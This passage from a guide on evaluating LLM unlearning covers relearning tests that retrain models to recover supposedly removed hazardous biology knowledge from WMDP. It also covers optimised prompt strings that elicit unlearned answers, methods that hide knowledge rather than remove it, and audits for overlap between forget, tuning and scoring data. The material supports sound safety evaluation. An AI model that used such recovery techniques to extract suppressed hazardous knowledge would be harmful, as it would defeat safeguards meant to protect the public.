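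Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to spurious correlations in TOFU, which would help a model even with authors it was not trained on. For instance, an invented author's name often suggests a country, and so a birthplace. Their paper describes the held-out questions as about different people. Each author has ten questions, so this is true only if all ten went to the same side of the split. A random sample of 500 would include at least one question about nearly every author. Whatever the cause, a rise after retraining on TOFU is evidence of hidden knowledge only to the extent that it exceeds the rise in a model that never learned the facts.

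A small enough retraining set can sometimes rule out reteaching without such a control. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakub Łucki and colleagues in which RMU reduced a model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on five samples from the retain set restored it to 62.4%. The model then answered over 400 more questions correctly, and five texts that are not about hazardous biology could hardly have taught it those answers.

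Under their own rule of *minimal information injection*, a test should put as little new information into the model as possible, and researchers should state how much they allowed. This limit should apply to information about the scoring questions. Deeb and Roger retrain on 628 facts, but these are independent of the scoring questions and so provide almost no information about them. A large amount of independent data is safer than a small amount of related data, and it gives hidden knowledge a better chance to appear.

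Feng and colleagues extend the concern to prompts. Some tests place an optimised string of 100 tokens before every question to get an unlearned model to answer. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a string can hold about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the correct answers to 55% of the WMDP biology questions. This shows only that the string could hold these answers. In the experiment they criticise, the researchers optimised the string on fewer than ten questions, which could not have supplied the answers to more than 1,200 others.

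The format of the scoring questions can also change how much the models appear to recover. After fine-tuning, the unlearned models in Feng and colleagues' experiments chose the right letter about as often as the original model. They recovered much less when scored by the probabilities of the full answer texts, especially after NPO. Retraining also needed fewer examples when its format matched that of the unlearning data. Choosing the right letter on new questions requires some information about the answers, so the recovery is real if a control model does not show it too. But it may be partial, and developers cannot infer from a score in one format what users could get from the model in another. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting several formats side by side.

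### What a failed recovery leaves open

If an unlearned model recovers much more than a suitable control, the knowledge was in its weights. If it does not recover, removal is only one of several possible reasons.

An unlearning method may hide each fact in a different part of the network. Deeb and Roger expect retraining on $T$ to fail in that case, because it works by undoing something that $T$ and $V$ have in common. Their positive control shows that the test can work when hiding is fairly selective, but it covered only one kind of hiding, which they built themselves.

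The retraining may also have been too weak or of the wrong kind. Some methods aim to make a model hard to fine-tune, and these can pass a relearning test without removing any knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested one such method, RepNoise, using a wider search over settings than they used elsewhere, and found that the model's accuracy was as good as that of the original model after fine-tuning. With a narrower search, they might have wrongly concluded that RepNoise had removed the knowledge. A mismatch in format, as in Yoon and colleagues' experiment, can lead to the same mistake. Researchers can guard against it by first running the retraining on a model with known hidden facts, and by reporting every setting they tried on the unlearned model.

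Unlearning may have damaged the model so badly that it can no longer output information it still contains. Testing the model on retain questions in the same format after retraining helps detect this. If it also fails those questions, its failure on $V$ is little evidence that the forget facts were removed.

Small question pools also make it harder to rule out a small amount of remaining knowledge. Two runs with 157 scoring questions each give 314 answers, and the 95% interval for a guesser's score extends about 5 percentage points on either side of chance. A result exactly at chance is therefore compatible with the model knowing around 6% of the facts. This hardly matters for a novelist's biography, but it might for hazardous biology, depending on which facts the model knows.

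As with filters, how much a developer should worry about relearning depends on how people can access the model. Anyone who has the weights can recover knowledge that returns after brief retraining. If people can use the model only through a chat window, making knowledge hard to reach may be enough, and Deeb and Roger accept that removal is a stronger property than safety strictly requires. They ask researchers to say whether a method is meant to remove knowledge or only to make it harder to reach. A method with the second aim can fail a relearning test and still achieve its purpose, as long as its developer does not describe the knowledge as removed.

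## Checking a plan for overlap before the runs

A reviewer can find much of the overlap before anyone trains a model by asking for a table of every dataset in the plan. The table below describes a hypothetical plan for unlearning hazardous biology with RMU.

| Data | Where it came from | Who or what sees it | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, 1,273 questions | Public benchmark | The language model that writes the forget text, the person choosing the retain weight, the relearning run (100 questions), the scoring program | Forget text, retain weight, relearning data, reported forgetting |
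| 1,273 forget passages | A language model, from each question and its answer | The unlearning runs | What to remove |
| Wikipedia text | Public website | The unlearning runs | What to keep |
| MMLU | Public benchmark | The person choosing the retain weight, the scoring program | Retain weight, reported general ability |

A dataset that produces a reported score should inform no other decision. This plan breaks the rule twice, with WMDP-Bio and with MMLU.

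The fault with MMLU is easy to miss because it concerns what the model should keep. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared eight earlier unlearning benchmarks for models that process images and text. Five tested models on the same data used for unlearning, and the other three only partly separated training data from test data. Two of those three split the forget set into training and test data but did not split the retain set. In one of their own runs, the model was less accurate on the forget questions used in training than on new forget questions, and more accurate on the retain questions used in training than on new retain questions. Testing on the training questions therefore made both forgetting and retention look better.

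The third column should list everyone and everything with access to the data, including language models that write or grade text and colleagues who saw pilot scores. Ożóg and colleagues describe their brand data this way. They use the training prompts to apply unlearning to the baseline models and to score candidate instructions for their own method, which steers a model with a written instruction. They froze all 80 final instructions before using the evaluation prompts.

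### Comparing the texts

The table contains only the overlap the planner knows about. To find the rest, someone has to compare the scoring questions with all the text that informs another decision, and should also compare them with one another. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who built the BLUR benchmark, found many duplicated and reworded questions in RWKU's forget set.

The fastest check looks for exact copies. A hash function turns a text into a short code, and identical texts give identical codes, so a program can compare long lists in seconds. The texts need normalising first, or the program will miss a match when one copy has a stray capital letter. *SkillReason* (2026), a paper on retrieving skills for AI agents, describes normalising text by unifying equivalent characters, ignoring case, and removing punctuation and surplus spaces.

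Hashing is worth doing even when nobody expects a match. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found exact copies of at least 49.5% of a set of logic puzzles in the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model. Olmo 3's developers had reported a score on those puzzles, and have since fixed the error. However, hashing misses copies that differ by even one word.

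Searching for shared word sequences finds text that has been slightly edited or quoted inside a longer passage. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, searches the training documents for any eight-word sequence from a test question. It gives rare sequences more weight and requires a closer match for short questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) measures the share of each question's 50-character stretches that appear in the training text. It labels a question clean below 20%, dirty at 80% or above, and suspicious in between.

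Multiple-choice options can cause false matches, so it is better to compare questions and options separately. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two different algebra questions that share the options "True, True", "False, False" and so on.

Searching for shared word sequences also misses most rewordings. Yang and colleagues tested a search for shared ten-word sequences on reworded MMLU questions in three subjects. Its F1 score was 0 in all three, meaning it correctly flagged none of the rewordings. Training on such rewordings raised a 13-billion-parameter Llama model's MMLU accuracy from 54.8% to 85.9%. Spiesberger and colleagues found training examples that would teach a model to solve a test problem without copying its text. No standard method removed more than 6.5% of them.

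Embeddings can find many of these rewordings. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two texts' embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. But the right threshold for flagging a match can vary by subject. In Yang and colleagues' data, a threshold of 0.8 suited abstract algebra but missed reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 flagged many unrelated algebra questions. Deeb and Roger also needed different thresholds for biology and cybersecurity. Similarity also reflects a question's subject as much as the fact it tests, so two questions about different genes of one virus may score higher than two that test the same fact in different terms.

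To decide whether a forget passage and a scoring question share a fact, a reader should ask whether learning the passage would help someone answer the question. Only one of the five keyword matches that Hu and colleagues read for the SHRED paper shared a fact by this test.

A language model can do the first reading. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the nearest matches from an embedding search, and this method scored at least 0.94 on their MMLU tests. Spiesberger and colleagues checked a similar judge against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It caught at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task, but missed 30.4% of the competitive-programming pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. A model judging forget text could make the same mistake when a passage states a general rule and the question is about one instance of it.

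The reader also needs to see more than the single nearest match. In Spiesberger and colleagues' search, 28.4% of the programming problems had a duplicate as their closest match, but 75.9% had one among the closest 100 in each training dataset. Even careful reading of pairs will miss an answer that can be inferred only by combining two passages.

### Setting a threshold on a labelled sample

In a made-up example, an auditor finds the five nearest forget passages for each of 500 scoring questions, groups the 2,500 pairs into bands by similarity, and reads 50 pairs from each band.

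| Cosine similarity | Pairs | Pairs read | Pairs sharing a fact | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 60 | 50 | 40 | 48 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 440 | 50 | 10 | 88 |
| Below 0.6 | 2,000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.8 would catch only 48 of about 136 real overlaps, although four in five of the pairs above it share a fact. Lowering it to 0.6 catches nearly all of them but requires reading 500 pairs.

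The zero in the bottom row doesn't rule out overlap. When none of $n$ sampled pairs shares a fact, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. With 50 pairs that is 6%, or up to 120 overlaps among the 2,000 pairs in the band. Reading 300 pairs from the band and finding none would lower the limit to 20.

An automatic judge makes a different kind of error by flagging unrelated pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues' judge did this for up to 5.5% of such pairs. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 130 of the roughly 2,360 pairs here that share nothing, almost as many as the real overlaps. To address this, the researchers had a stronger model review the flagged pairs.

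The audit in *SkillReason* is a good example of checking pairs below the similarity threshold. It compared 59,995 training queries with three test sets by their short character sequences, and no pair reached the threshold of 0.85. The researchers then lowered the threshold to 0.70 and read all nine pairs that appeared. The pairs concerned related tasks, but none was a copy or a light rewording.

### A published audit from November 2026

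In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) audited their data more thoroughly than most unlearning researchers. Their method gets a model to make statements that reference documents do not support, traces those statements to particular neurons and dampens those neurons. They kept the final test data out of every step, including choosing settings and deciding when to stop.

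To check the separation, they hashed the normalised prompts, the reference answers and the identifiers of the evidence documents. They found no exact overlap with the test data for TOFU, WMDP, PKU-SafeRLHF or either part of MUSE.

All three hashes can differ even when two questions cover the same fact. The tracing data might include the question "Which kind of novel made Carmen Montenegro's name?" and the test might include one about the genre she predominantly writes in. The prompts differ, the stored answers can be different sentences, and two documents that both mention her historical novels have different identifiers. This overlap in facts would be acceptable on TOFU, but on WMDP it would limit the claim to the facts that the tracing data covered.

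The tracing data may have included rewordings. In a separate test on TOFU, the method picked 512 prompts from a pool in which 5% concerned the target, and 64% of its picks were correct. The pool therefore held at least 328 target prompts, so it must have had more than 6,500 prompts in total, but TOFU has only 4,000 questions. Zhang and colleagues do not say where the others came from.

They also compared four sources of tracing prompts. Accuracy on WMDP was 27.8% with random training prompts, 25.3% with paraphrases, 24.6% with all the training forget prompts and 24.4% with their default selection, so the method evidently doesn't depend on one particular list. But all four sources had passed the same exact-match test, so the comparison doesn't show how far overlap would lower the score. They could have measured that by adding a fifth source made of reworded test questions.

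In a later appendix, Zhang and colleagues went beyond hashes by comparing source documents, shared five-word sequences and sentence embeddings. They found no shared sources and no pair with a cosine similarity above 0.90. The highest similarities on the five datasets ranged from 0.79 to 0.88. Pairs that close are worth reading, but the paper reports no manual check of them. They rightly state that their audit covers only the measures they used.

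A text comparison would also not explain one of their results. After unlearning, accuracy on the physics, law and economics questions from MMLU was 14–16%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Unless the scoring program counted missing answers as wrong, the model was probably avoiding the correct option, which would be hard to do without some information about it.

### The invented plan, repaired

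The plan at the start of this section has four faults. Suppose that it tries six retain weights and then runs one relearning test.

1. **The forget text comes from the scoring questions.** Every tested fact is in the forget set, so a low score says nothing about other hazardous biology.
2. **The retain weight is chosen on the scoring questions.** With six weights, picking the best lowers the score by luck by up to about 1.6 points on average, and it may favour a model that has merely become bad at the format.
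3. **Relearning uses 100 scored questions.** A model that scores 30% and then memorises those 100 rises to 35.5% without recovering anything else.
4. **MMLU is used both for tuning and for the report.** The retained ability may look better than it is.

At most, this plan could show that the chosen model gets fewer of these 1,273 questions right in their usual format after training on text that contains their facts. Showing that the model lost those facts would require testing it on new rewordings of the questions. The relearning test is still informative if the score stays low, because the leaked answers could only have raised the score.

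Scoring all 1,273 questions, as in *Leak@k*, is normal practice and does no harm when the questions have no other use. Here the team also needs them for other purposes, so it has to divide them into pools. It should first group questions that share a fact or a source paper, then assign each group to a single pool.

| Pool | Questions | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | About 509 | Writing the forget text, later the relearning data |
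| Tuning | About 255 | Choosing the retain weight and the relearning settings |
| Scoring | About 509 | The reported scores only |

The team chooses the retain weight using the tuning pool and MMLU's separate validation questions, then reports results on the MMLU test questions. At 30% accuracy, the 95% interval on the scoring pool is about ±4 points, compared with ±2.5 for the full set.

The relearning data now comes from the unlearning pool and uses the same multiple-choice format as the scoring questions. By design, the facts in that pool do not help answer the scoring questions. The team should retrain the original model in the same way for comparison. The general college biology text from Hu and colleagues' BLUR would make a milder second test. Before using the BLUR text most closely related to WMDP, the team should check it for overlap, because its subjects came from WMDP test questions.

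With three learning rates tried in each relearning test, the repair adds five training runs.

| Training runs | Original plan | Repaired plan | Repaired plan, then pools swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, six retain weights | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Relearning, unlearned model | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Relearning, original model | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 7 | 12 | 24 |

The last column is optional. Because the unlearning and scoring pools are the same size, the team can swap them and repeat the procedure from the original model. This gives scores on 1,018 questions and narrows the interval to about ±2.8 points, as long as nobody changes the method after seeing the first result.

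The repaired plan can support the claim that unlearning some hazardous biology also lowered accuracy on other facts in the same benchmark. It is riskier to claim that accuracy fell across hazardous biology as a whole. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on copies of half of a set of murder-mystery puzzles, its accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to 87%, while its score on a related benchmark stayed flat. The related benchmark was a weak check because the model scored close to chance on it. Unlearning could spread from one half of WMDP to the other in the same way, through the style of the questions. A small set of short-answer questions by other writers would help to rule this out.

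### Reporting overlap that remains

Sometimes overlap is unavoidable. A developer who must remove a credit card number from a model has to test for that number, and Chew and colleagues accept that testing on the training data may be adequate for such exact strings. In other cases, the benchmark is too small to divide or its subjects are too closely connected to separate.

*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) attributes a modest drop in retained performance on MUSE to words and names that the splits share. This disclosure is useful, but readers also need to know how many questions are affected. K2-Horizon's decontamination figures are more precise. At most 0.026% of documents in any part of the training data contained a match, and each match has a recorded file and line.

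A precise overlap rate can still mislead if it counts documents rather than test questions. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicated any given task in a programming benchmark, yet every task had at least one duplicate. Unlearning papers should therefore report the share of *scoring questions* that overlap with the forget data, the tuning data and the relearning data. They should also state the threshold, the highest similarity found, how many pairs a person read, and how many of those pairs shared a fact. The claim in the abstract should be consistent with the overlap reported.

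### Reanalysing finished runs

A team that discovers overlap after the runs can often recover some usable results without further training, if it saved the answer to every question. Someone who has not seen the results should first mark each scoring question as covered or not covered by the forget data. In the following invented example, the forget data covered 400 of 509 questions.

| Questions | Correct before unlearning | Correct after |
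|---|---|---|
| Covered (400) | 256 (64%) | 112 (28%) |
| Not covered (109) | 68 (62%) | 55 (50%) |
| All (509) | 324 (64%) | 167 (33%) |

The score fell by 31 points overall, by 36 points on covered questions and by 12 on the others. If 20 of the uncovered questions went from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right, the 95% interval for the 12-point fall is about 3 to 21 points. Unlearning probably did lower the score on questions that the forget data doesn't cover, but by much less than 31 points.

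When researchers sample several answers to each question, they can compare success rates question by question. Spiesberger and colleagues did this with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether rises outweigh falls or the reverse. They preferred it to a t-test because many questions had success rates near 0% or 100%.

A team that tuned on the scoring questions can also partly repair the problem if it saved the answers from every configuration. It can split the questions into two halves, keeping related questions together, then pick the best configuration on one half and score it on the other. Repeating this over many splits and averaging the scores removes most of the luck in the choice. This does not help if the model is failing on the question format, because both halves use the same format.

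For a relearning test, the team should drop the questions used in retraining and any that test the same facts, then recompute every model's score on the rest. In the invented plan, that leaves at most 1,173 questions. Reanalysis can't support that plan's claim about hazardous biology in general, because the forget text covered every question. The team would have to write new questions to test that claim.
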